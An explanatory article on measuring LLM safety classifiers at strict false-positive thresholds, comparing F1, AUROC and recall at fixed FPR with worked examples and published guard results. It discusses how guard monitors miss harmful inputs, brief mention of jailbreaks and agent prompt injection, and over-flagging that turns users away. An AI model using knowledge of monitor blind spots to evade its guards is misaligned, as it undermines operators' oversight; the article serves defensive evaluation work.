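# Evaluating safety classifiers for language models at strict false-positive thresholds

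## What does a safety classifier decide, and why must it raise so few false alarms?

A safety classifier, or guard, is a program that judges whether a prompt to a language model, or the model's response, is harmful. It works alongside the model's own safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Users can often get around that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model comply with a forbidden request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues noted in *HarmBench* (2024) that filtering by guards is the most widely used in production of the defences that developers put around a model rather than into it.

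A safety classifier can miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Nearly everything people send to a chatbot is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a very large number of them.

### Where a guard sits

A guard can check the prompt before it reaches the model. In the usual arrangement, as *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes it, the system intercepts the prompt, one or more guards classify it, and an unsafe verdict leads to a block or a warning. A guard can also check the response before the user sees it, usually with the prompt as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses separate instructions for these two tasks. Its illustration pairs a harmless prompt with a harmful response: a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

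Chat products usually show a response while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished text comes after the user has read any harmful part. Streaming guards check the text as it is written. *FreoStream* (2026) defines this formally. At step $t$, the guard takes the prompt $x$, the text so far $y_{<t}$ and the newest token $y_t$ (a word or part of one), and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). *SentGuard* (2026) argues that because tokens are fragments of meaning, checking each one requires constant calls to the guard and makes its decisions unstable. Its own guard checks whole sentences and releases only text that has passed. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also works from partial text, but it estimates how harmful the likely continuations are instead of waiting for a violation to appear.

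When a response is streamed, a false alarm can cut off a harmless response partway through. A token-level guard has 500 chances to make this mistake in a 500-token response, so an operator can infer very little from its per-token error rate about the share of harmless responses it will interrupt.

### Four ways to build one

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example of a language model used as a safety classifier. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on part of a set of about 14,000 prompts and responses that an expert team had labelled. The model's input contains an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation. Its output starts with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by the codes of the categories violated.

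An encoder with a classification head is smaller than a language model guard and generates no text. It reads the whole input at once and turns it into a vector, and a final layer uses the vector to compute a score for each class. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards. The three encoders had 110 to 270 million parameters, while the language models had up to 20 billion.

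A probe is a small classifier whose input is the internal activations of the model it protects. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe doesn't need a second model. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, is a recent example. It trains only the probe and keeps the protected model frozen. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the serving overhead was between 0.82% and 2.26%.

The fourth kind, the reasoning guard, writes a chain of reasoning before it gives its verdict. The other three are label-only guards, which give the verdict directly. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write out the steps leading to the correct label for each of about 127,000 labelled examples. They then trained Llama models of three sizes to produce both the steps and the label. A second round of training concentrated on hard cases, which the model got right in some samples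 and wrong in others. Their largest guard beat Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard of the same size, by an average of 20.84 points of F1 (defined below). Reasoning takes time and costs money on every request, so Chu and colleagues left it out of their own guard.

### From a score to a decision

A safety classifier usually bases its verdict on a harm score, a number that is higher the more likely the input is to be harmful. Llama Guard's score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first token. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) score reasoning guards similarly. They let the model finish its reasoning, then take the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one.

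The operator picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system flags an input $x$ when its harm score $s(x) \geq \tau$. A threshold of 0.5 is a natural default because, with two labels, it selects the more likely one, but it is not special in any other way. A guard that scores several categories of harm can have a threshold for each, so an operator can be strict about weapons and relaxed about swearing. *PGuard* does this and also has separate thresholds for prompts and responses.

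Some guards return a label instead of a score, but the way an operator treats the labels can still act as a threshold. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba, has a middle class called "controversial", and Chu and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide what to do with it. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe instead of safe, the share of harmful inputs that the same model caught rose from 46.75% to 83.97%, while the share of its flags that were correct fell from 89.12% to 68.79%.

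### Counting the mistakes

Testing a guard at one threshold produces four counts, which make up the confusion matrix: harmful inputs flagged (true positives, TP), harmful inputs passed (false negatives, FN), benign inputs flagged (false positives, FP) and benign inputs passed (true negatives, TN). The usual metrics are ratios calculated from these counts.

- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags: $\text{FPR} = FP/(FP+TN)$.
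- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful inputs that it flags: $\text{recall} = TP/(TP+FN)$.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: $\text{precision} = TP/(TP+FP)$.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$.
- The ROC curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom: the points $(\text{FPR}(\tau), \text{TPR}(\tau))$.
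- AUROC, the area under that curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half: $P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$.

Harsh and colleagues ranked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard first. Of all test inputs, 46.0% were true positives, 8.8% false negatives, 20.9% false positives and 24.4% true negatives. The guard therefore had a recall of 84%, a precision of 69% and an F1 of 0.76. Its false-positive rate was 46%, meaning that it flagged nearly half of the texts labelled safe.

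That last rate reflects the test as much as the guard. All the safe texts came from one collection of snippets, and "safe" meant only that an automatic toxicity score was no higher than 0.5, so many of them must have been borderline. *PGuard* reports that a larger Qwen guard flagged 0.43% of prompts in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions written by a model. An FPR applies only to a particular guard, threshold and set of benign inputs.

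### Ten million requests

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful requests and 9,990,000 benign ones. A guard that catches 80% of the harmful requests would catch 8,000.

| FPR | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,198,800 | 8,000 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99,900 | 8,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 4,995 | 8,000 | 61.6% |

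At 12%, about one flag in 150 is right. Better recall hardly helps, since a guard that caught every harmful request at that rate would still have a precision of only 0.8%. With $\pi$ for the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the FPR has to come down to about 0.08%. (Holding recall at 80% flatters the bottom row. A lower FPR needs a higher threshold, which normally costs recall; at 40% recall the precision there would be 44%.)

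The same guard would look fine on a typical benchmark. Harsh and colleagues' test data were 54.7% unsafe, and with that mix a guard with 80% recall and a 12% FPR has a precision of 89%.

Whether a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic depends on the service and on what counts as harm. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that 7.1% of prompts to a public chatbot demo were toxic. In *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of conversations from a free, anonymous ChatGPT service, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%, and most of what one of them flagged was sexual. A company's coding assistant presumably sees far less of this content. A guard with 80% recall and a 1% FPR would have a precision of 86% at a base rate of 7.1%, compared with 7% at 1 in 1,000. The number of harmless requests flagged per 10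 million requests would change much less, from 92,900 to 99,900. Operators therefore have good reason to set a false-positive budget, meaning a highest acceptable FPR, rather than a target for precision.

Harsh and colleagues instead treat recall as the primary metric, because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. That is often true when comparing one miss with one false alarm. But in the example above, raising the FPR from 1% to 12% adds 1,098,900 false alarms. Even if this lifted recall from 80% to 100%, it would catch 2,000 more harmful requests, or one for about every 550 added false alarms. An operator might accept that ratio for requests about nerve agents, but it is hard to imagine anyone accepting it for profanity, which is one of the categories in their benchmark.

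### How large a budget?

How many false alarms are tolerable depends mostly on what a flag triggers. If it triggers a refusal, every false alarm turns a user away for no reason, and Chegini and colleagues warn that a guard which flags 10% of benign queries may drive people off the service. If a flag sends the request to a human reviewer, the limit is the reviewers' time. At one minute each, the 107,900 flags in the middle row of the table would take about 1,800 hours to read, and the 12,995 in the bottom row about 217.

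When the second check is automatic, the first stage can raise more false alarms because each one takes far fewer resources to review. *PGuard* reports a test in which a probe scores everything and a reasoning guard reviews only what the probe flags. The probe flagged 0.215% of responses to the Alpaca instructions, and after review the system blocked 0.056%, or 16 responses. The guard can't catch anything the probe missed, so adding it can raise precision but not recall. If the probe's threshold is too strict, harmful responses will get through without being reviewed.

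Researchers often report recall at an FPR of 1%, which is a convention and not a universal production standard. Chegini and colleagues write that real deployments often need rates below 1%, and Anthropic has reported refusal rates well under 1% for classifiers on its own models. Researchers who study privacy attacks measure recall at an FPR under 0.1%, according to Chegini and colleagues, while those who study how to detect unfamiliar inputs commonly fix recall at 95% and report the FPR.

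Many published guards exceed even a 1% false-positive rate on realistic prompts. In the comparison in *PGuard*, most guards flagged well under 1% of the Alpaca instructions, but earlier guards flagged between 1.45% and 14.98% of the WildChat prompts.

### The test sets

Six collections turn up again and again in evaluations of guards.

- ToxicChat has 10,166 real prompts, almost all in English, which users sent to a demo of the open chatbot Vicuna.
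- WildGuardTest, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, has 1,725 synthetic prompts with responses, harmful and benign, some direct and some disguised as jailbreaks, with labels from three human annotators each.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, which Mazeika and colleagues wrote for testing attacks on models; guard evaluations use its prompts, all of them harmful, and a separate set of model responses.
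- XSTest, from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts; Rao and colleagues later built a set of model responses on it for testing guards.
- BeaverTails, from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, has more than 300,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs across 14 categories of harm, over 55% of them unsafe.
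- WildChat has about a million real conversations with ChatGPT in 68 languages, and evaluators use it as a stand-in for ordinary traffic, though the share of prompts a guard flags there is a true FPR only if somebody has first taken out the toxic ones.

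## Why can F1, accuracy and AUROC hide differences at low false-positive rates?

Most evaluations on these test sets report a guard's performance as one number, usually F1. But two guards with almost the same F1 can catch very different shares of harmful requests when an operator sets both to a 1% false-positive rate. F1 and accuracy hide this difference because they are calculated at a single threshold and depend on how much of the test set is harmful. AUROC covers all thresholds and doesn't depend on the share of harmful requests, but almost all of the area it measures is at false-positive rates that few operators would accept.

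### F1 depends on what is in the test set

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $T$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. As shares of all inputs, true positives are $\pi T$, false negatives are $\pi(1-T)$ and false positives are $(1-\pi)F$. Putting these into $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi T}{\pi T + \pi + (1-\pi)F}.$$

$T$ and $F$ depend on the threshold, which in most papers is the guard's default, usually 0.5. The people who built the test set determine $\pi$.

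A guard that flags everything has $T = F = 1$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, where 54.7% of the texts were unsafe, this is 0.707, and eight of the 14 guards scored lower. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so $\pi = 1$. F1 then doesn't depend on the false-positive rate, and flagging everything gives an F1 of 1.

A check by Harsh and colleagues also shows how much F1 can change when the guards' outputs stay the same. They varied the toxicity score above which a text counts as unsafe, normally 0.5. As this cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the benchmark fell from 90.6% to 24.5%. The Qwen guard flagged the same two-thirds of the texts throughout. Its recall rose from 71% to 92%, but its F1 fell from 0.819 to 0.494. The F1 ranking of the five leading guards reversed exactly, with the Qwen guard first and IBM's Granite Guardian last at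 a cut-off of 0.3, and the other way round at 0.7. Moving the cut-off changes which texts count as unsafe as well as how many, so this isn't a pure test of the base rate. The paper describes its rankings as stable, which is true of the ranking by recall but not the ranking by F1.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a guard classifies correctly, is $\pi T + (1-\pi)(1-F)$, where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, $T$ is the true-positive rate and $F$ is the false-positive rate. When harmful inputs are rare, the first term hardly matters. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is harmful, a program that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy can mislead even on a benchmark where harmful inputs are more common. Of the XSTest responses, 78 are harmful and 368 benign, so flagging nothing would be 82.5% accurate. A reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues trained was 84.8% accurate on these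 responses, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught none of the harmful ones.

### Two guards that change places

Two hypothetical guards screen 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign inputs. At its default threshold, guard A flags 850 of the harmful inputs and guard B flags 880. Each also flags 120 benign ones. A's F1 is $1700/1970 = 0.863$ and B's is $1760/2000 = 0.88$, so B looks slightly better. When both thresholds are raised until each guard flags only 10 benign inputs, A still catches 450 harmful inputs and B catches 100.

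| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at the default threshold (12% FPR) | 85% | 88% |
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| F1 at the default threshold | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 45% | 10% |
| F1 at the default threshold, base rate 1 in 1,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0145 |
| F1 at 1% FPR, base rate 1 in 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.018 |

The first three rows give no sign of the result in the fourth. B gives a few benign inputs such high scores that a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes 780 of the 880 harmful inputs B would otherwise catch. F1 and accuracy at the default threshold don't reflect this problem because they ignore how far above the threshold a score lies.

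The last two rows show results for the service from the previous section, where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. At its default threshold, A's F1 is 0.014 in the service, down from 0.863 on the balanced test set. Raising the threshold to reach a 1% FPR increases A's F1 to 0.079 in the service but lowers it to 0.616 on the test set. Someone who chose between these two thresholds by F1 on the test set would therefore choose the worse one for the service.

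### The same reversal in real guards

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. It compares Iris, a label-only model from the company Reflection for reviewing logged conversations, with seven open models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. The closest rival by F1 was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to reason about a written policy before giving a verdict. Its F1 was 88.5%, against 88.8% for Iris. When each model could flag at most 10% of the safe requests, DeepSeek caught 87.3% of the harmful requests and Iris caught 88.6%. At a limit of 5%, Iris still caught 78.6%, but DeepSeek caught 46.6%, missing 602 of the 1,291 harmful requests it had caught at the 10% limit.

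In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B had an F1 of 76.5%, 12 points below DeepSeek, but at the 5% false-positive limit it caught 66.1% of unsafe requests, almost 20 points more than DeepSeek. This is partly because GPT-OSS-Safeguard already met the limit by default, flagging 4.8% of safe requests, while DeepSeek flagged 8.6% and needed a stricter threshold. DeepSeek's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold can do little to separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

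This was the developer's own test, and Iris had learned the policy behind the labels during training, while the other two models only read it in a prompt. Iris's lead could well shrink on other tests. The reversal between DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-Safeguard is harder to dismiss, because Ovalle and colleagues built neither model and gave both the same policy.

### A strip one hundredth wide

AUROC covers every threshold and doesn't change with the base rate, but performance at low false-positive rates has little effect on it. The ROC plot is a square with sides of length 1, so the region between 0 and 1% FPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the total area. For example, a guard that catches everything without a single false alarm has an AUROC of 1.00. A guard that catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUROC of 0.99, even though it is useless at any FPR limit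 below 1%.

Guards A and B also have nearly equal AUROCs. Connecting the known points on each ROC curve with straight lines, from the origin through the points at 1% and 12% false-positive rates to the top right corner, gives areas of 0.888 for A and 0.882 for B. Most readers would treat A's lead of 0.006 as a tie, and less than a third of that lead comes from false-positive rates below 1%.

Recall never falls as the FPR rises, so a guard that catches 90% of harmful inputs at a 1% FPR also catches at least 90% at every higher FPR, and its AUROC can't be below about 0.89. However, a guard with an AUROC of 0.98 may catch no harmful inputs at a 1% FPR.

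### The argument from privacy research

Researchers studying privacy attacks worked through this argument some years before developers of safety classifiers did. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a trained model and one example, and tries to tell whether the example was in the model's training data. Such attacks were usually scored by AUROC, or by accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to this practice in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

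"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first is a serious breach of privacy for the people it identifies, while the second is useless.

Carlini and colleagues showed the problem in a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, the attack was 60% accurate, but its recall was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. The attack was good at recognising pictures that had *not* been in the training data,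 and accuracy counts those correct answers equally. Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, for a quick comparison, reporting recall at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

The argument applies only partly to guards. An attacker who exposes a few people with certainty has succeeded even if recall is tiny, but a guard also needs enough recall at a low false-positive rate to be useful. A guard that catches only 0.1% of harmful requests has failed, even if every request it flags is harmful.

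### Other ways to look at the low end

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend it for data in which one class is rare. In their example with 20 inputs, a classifier has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 40%. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 0.60. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, its precision falls to 0.33, while recall, FPR and accuracy stay the same. For a given test set, precision-recall and ROC curves contain the same information but make different parts of it easy to see. Saito and Rehmsmeier cite Davis and Goadrich (2006) for the result that each point on one curve corresponds to a single point on the other.

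For guards, this helps only if the test set resembles real traffic, and few test sets do. On the balanced test set, guards A and B have precisions of 98% and 91% at a 1% FPR, so both would appear near the top of the plot. With 1 harmful request in 1,000, their precisions are 4.3% and 1.0%. The area under the curve (AUPRC) also changes with the base rate. A guard that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to $\pi$, which is about 0.55 on the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues and 0.001 in the service. Chu and colleagues chose AUPRC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but AUPRCs from test sets with different proportions of harmful requests aren't comparable. Carlini and colleagues preferred recall and FPR because they don't depend on the base rate, which is usually unknown in practice. An operator who knows the base rate can calculate precision with the formula in the previous section.

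Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to some maximum FPR, usually divided by that maximum so that a perfect guard gets 1. With the same straight lines as before, A gets 0.225 and B gets 0.05 up to a 1% FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports recall at low FPR together with partial AUROC and treats full AUROC as supplementary. It argues that partial AUROC is more stable because it summarizes a stretch of the curve, whereas recall at one FPR depends on a single point.

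Partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of FPRs, can hide a point within that range where two classifiers' curves cross. Ovalle and colleagues report partial AUROC for FPRs from 0 to 10%, where DeepSeek gets 0.479 on requests and another general-purpose model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gets 0.476. At the 5% limit GLM caught more harmful requests (51.2% against 46.6%), but at 10% DeepSeek caught more (87.3% against 80.5%). For an operator with a 1% FPR limit, nine-tenths of the range is also irrelevant, a problem that partial AUROC shares with full AUROC to a lesser degree.

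Stretching the low end of the FPR axis lets readers choose their own false-positive budget. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up a quarter of the width, compared with less than a hundredth on a linear axis. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a gentler version, the concentrated ROC plot, which replaces each FPR $x$ with $(1-e^{-\alpha x})/(1-e^{-\alpha})$. With $\alpha = 7$, the range below 1% takes up nearly 7% of the axis. These plots show where two guards' ROC curves cross, but they don't give a single number for ranking the guards. They also magnify the part of the curve supported by the least data. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a single false alarm produces an FPR of 0.4%.

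### Granite Guardian's table

By December 2024, developers of guard models had begun to borrow from the privacy literature. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024), which describes IBM's family of guards, reports recall at FPRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and cites a paper on privacy defences by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr for the idea. It compares nine guards on a pool of public test sets that includes ToxicChat and BeaverTails.

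| Guard | AUROC | F1 | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 66.0% | 23.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.824 | 0.659 | 61.7% | 22.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.796 | 0.656 | 54.6% | 24.7% | 5.4% |

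AUROC, F1 and recall at a 10% FPR all rank the five guards in the same order, but recall at a 1% FPR ranks them differently. At 1%, Llama Guard 3 8B ranks above Granite Guardian, and the 1-billion-parameter model, which is last on the other three measures, scores slightly higher than Llama Guard 2 8B. The first-generation Llama Guard 7B and the third-generation Llama Guard 3 8B have almost identical AUROCs, but at a 1% FPR the newer model catches 32.0% of harmful inputs and the older one 22.4%.

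At a 0.1% FPR the older classifier is ahead again, but I would not rely on that column because the pooled test sets contain about 6,700 benign inputs, so 0.1% is only about seven false alarms.

Padhi and colleagues warn that AUROC can mislead when an application needs a low FPR. But their abstract leads with the AUROC of 0.871, and the table is in an appendix.

### What guard papers report in 2026

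Most papers on guards still put aggregate figures first. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports mainly accuracy and macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class), and *Case as Judge* (2026) uses precision, recall and macro F1. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) relies on AUPRC and on F1 at a threshold of 0.5, although it acknowledges that the real ratio of harmful to benign inputs is often unknown. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 in the main results and false-positive rates in an appendix.

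*TRACE* (2026) and *BabelSafe* (2026) report false-positive rates (FPRs), but only at each guard's default verdict. Because the FPR differs between guards, readers can't tell whether a guard with higher recall is better at the task or just flags more readily. A guard that flags almost nothing also has an excellent FPR, so *BabelSafe* highlights the best rates only among guards with a recall of at least 50%. Setting every guard to the same FPR would make this cutoff unnecessary.

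*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for finance, medicine and law. It leads with F1, but an appendix gives recall at 1% and 5% FPR for a dozen guards. The appendix also shows that how guards compare at one low FPR is a poor guide to how they compare at another. On the paper's expert-labelled prompts, the first and third generations of Llama Guard have similar recall at 1% FPR (37.8% and 35.5%), but at 5% FPR recall is 71.4% for the first and 50.6% for the third.

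*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) covers the widest range of thresholds, with FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on WildChat. One guard caught 68% of a set of 105 requests at a 10% FPR, 24% at 1% and none at 0.1%. After the researchers fine-tuned it, it caught 97%, 88% and 60% at the same rates. Comparing the two versions only at 10% would show a useful improvement but miss that only the fine-tuned version caught any of the requests at 0.1%.

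F1 probably persists because it is easy to compute. It requires only a label from each guard, whereas recall at a chosen FPR requires a score, and a closed service may return only a verdict.

### When an average is good enough

Aggregate measures have advantages. AUROC uses all the test data because it compares every harmful input with every benign one. By contrast, recall at a 1% FPR on 1,000 benign inputs depends on the scores of the ten or so highest-scoring ones, and a couple of wrong labels among them can change it substantially. A developer choosing between versions of a model on a few hundred examples may therefore learn more from an area under the ROC curve. Ovalle and colleagues used partial AUROC up to a 10% FPR to decide how many layers of their base model to keep, testing on 514 requests and 552 responses.

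People who publish a benchmark also can't know what false-positive rate a reader will accept. A hospital, a games company and a team that reviews old logs would each pick a different one, and AUROC at least isn't tied to any one of them. Higher rates also matter where false alarms do little harm. Someone removing harmful text from a large training set may not mind losing one harmless document in ten. If reviewers work through a queue in order of harm score and get through most of it, they care about something close to what AUROC measures, which is the chance that a harmful item ranks above a harmless one.

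AUROC can also serve as a first filter. In Padhi and colleagues' comparison of nine guards, the four with an AUROC below 0.79 caught between 17.9% and 19.3% of harmful inputs at a 1% FPR, and the five above 0.79 caught between 22.4% and 32.0%. However, the guard with the highest AUROC did not catch the most harmful inputs at that FPR.

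## How is recall at a fixed false-positive rate measured, and how certain is the figure?

To measure a guard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, an evaluator finds the score threshold at which the guard flags about 1% of a set of benign inputs, then calculates the share of harmful inputs it flags at that threshold. The threshold depends on the few benign inputs with the highest scores, so tied scores, rounding and small test sets can change the result a lot.

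### The procedure

1. Run the guard on every input and record the harm scores.
2. Sort the scores of the threshold-setting set, which contains only benign inputs, and find their $(1-\alpha)$ quantile, the value that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. With 1,000 benign inputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score, so that the guard flags ten.
3. Freeze this threshold.
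4. Apply it to harmful inputs and to new benign inputs, and count the flags. The share of harmful inputs flagged is the recall, and the share of new benign inputs flagged is the realised FPR.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) set a threshold for DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop injected instructions from spreading between AI agents. DonkeyRail flags an agent's email reply if it is too similar to the emails the agent retrieved. Xiao scored 192 legitimate replies by the model GPT-6 Luna and put the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three false positives (1.6%). The threshold produced none, which is possible only if the four highest scores were equal. On 192 legitimate replies built from other templates, the same threshold flagged 15 (7.8%).

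Many evaluations choose the threshold on the test set itself instead of on a separate set. Chegini and colleagues do this for each benchmark. This gives a point on each benchmark's ROC curve, which is a reasonable way to compare guards on the same inputs. It can't show whether a threshold will keep its FPR on new data, because the evaluator chose the threshold so that the FPR on the test set was at most 1%. If Xiao had set the threshold on the second batch of replies, the 15 false alarms would not have appeared. Setting a threshold for each benchmark also means that an average over nine benchmarks combines results from nine thresholds, whereas an operator usually uses one.

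### Reading a score from a generative guard

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, a study of models that check their own answers, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that can express each verdict and rescale the two sums. For a guard, the same formula is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{v\in V_{\text{unsafe}}} q(v)}{\sum_{v\in V_{\text{unsafe}}} q(v) + \sum_{v\in V_{\text{safe}}} q(v)},$$

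where $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at the position of the verdict, and the sets $V$ contain variants such as the same word with and without a capital.

A label-only guard can give its verdict straight after the input. Chegini and colleagues add the opening of a JSON answer, up to where the label belongs, and read the probabilities at that position. For a reasoning guard, they do the same after the reasoning. The score then depends on the reasoning the guard wrote, so a second run can give a different score for the same input.

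Chu and colleagues use a variant of the normalised score for Llama Guard. If the first token is "unsafe", the score is that token's probability; if it is "safe", the score is 1 minus that token's probability. The variant can rank inputs differently from the normalised score. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" 50%, "safe" 10% and other tokens 40% on one input, and "unsafe" 60% and "safe" 40% on another. The normalised scores are 0.83 and 0.60, but the variant gives 0.50 and 0.60. The choice matters only if the guard gives other tokens substantial probability, and Chegini and colleagues found that the two labels usually had nearly all the probability.

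Recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $s(x)\geq\tau$ exactly when $g(s(x))\geq g(\tau)$, so the guard flags the same inputs when it applies the threshold $g(\tau)$ to the transformed scores. An evaluator can therefore replace a probability $p$ with its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, without changing the result. A strictly increasing recalibration, which might make a score of 0.9 correspond to a 90% chance of harm, won't change recall at 1% FPR either, though it can change F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

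Log-odds are useful because they spread out scores that crowd together near 1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of AI agents, uses them for all its thresholds. Model servers often return only the most likely tokens, so the researchers request the top 100. If neither verdict appears there, they exclude the input and count an error instead of giving it a mid-scale score. If only one appears, they keep the score but count it separately, because they can't measure the gap between the verdicts. With one model, Gemma, 84% to 99% of scores were at the floor of this window.

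The same researchers ran every scoring job twice. On a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the median change in log-odds between runs was between 0.2 and 0.5. On dense models it was about $10^{-8}$. A mixture-of-experts guard can flag an input near the threshold on one run and pass it on the next.

### When scores tie

Suppose a guard gives a score of 1.0 to 80 of 1,000 benign inputs and 850 of 1,000 harmful ones, and lower scores to the rest. No threshold gives a 1% FPR, because a threshold of 1.0 flags 8% of the benign inputs and any higher threshold flags nothing. So the recall "at 1% FPR" depends on how the evaluator's code handles the tie.

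| Rule | Benign inputs flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 99% quantile of the benign scores (1.0) and flag scores equal to it | 8% | 85% |
| Choose the lowest threshold with an FPR of at most 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw a straight line between the two ROC points and read it at 1% | 1% on average | 10.6% |

The last figure comes from the line between (0, 0) and (0.08, 0.85), whose height at 0.01 is $0.85 \times 0.01/0.08 = 0.106$. An operator could achieve this recall by flagging each input that scores 1.0 with a probability of one in eight. Gulati and Wunder break ties in this way when they select a fixed number of answers for review, and average over the random choice. This makes sense for a reviewer with limited slots, but it is a bad policy for a guard that blocks requests, because a user whose harmful request is blocked can send it again and will get through seven times out of eight.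 It is more honest here to report zero and note that 8% of benign inputs share the top score.

A recall of exactly zero is a good reason to check for tied scores. Chegini and colleagues' reasoning guard had zero recall on the XSTest responses, where an FPR of at most 1% allows three false alarms. At least four benign responses must therefore have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring harmful one. Recall is zero whether they tied with it or scored higher. Reasoning guards are prone to ties because their scores tend to lie close to 0 or 1. Guards that state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 are also prone to ties.

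### Ties that come from rounding

Some ties are created by rounding. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing few digits. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives its relative rounding error as up to about 0.0039, roughly eight times that of FP16, another 16-bit format. Just below 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0039 apart, so every probability above about 0.998 is rounded to exactly 1. This makes all scores with log-odds above 6.2 identical. The limit is about 8.3 in FP16 and 17.3 in the 32-bit format FP32.

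Floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1, so this rounding mainly affects high harm scores, which determine recall at a low FPR. Recording the probability of "safe" instead of "unsafe" would avoid much of the loss of precision.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) counted the records tied at the decision threshold when two language models performed an income-prediction task. Rounding the models' logits, the raw numbers from which they compute probabilities, to BF16 left 132 ties for one model and 177 for the other. Rounding the same logits to FP16 left 10 and 26.

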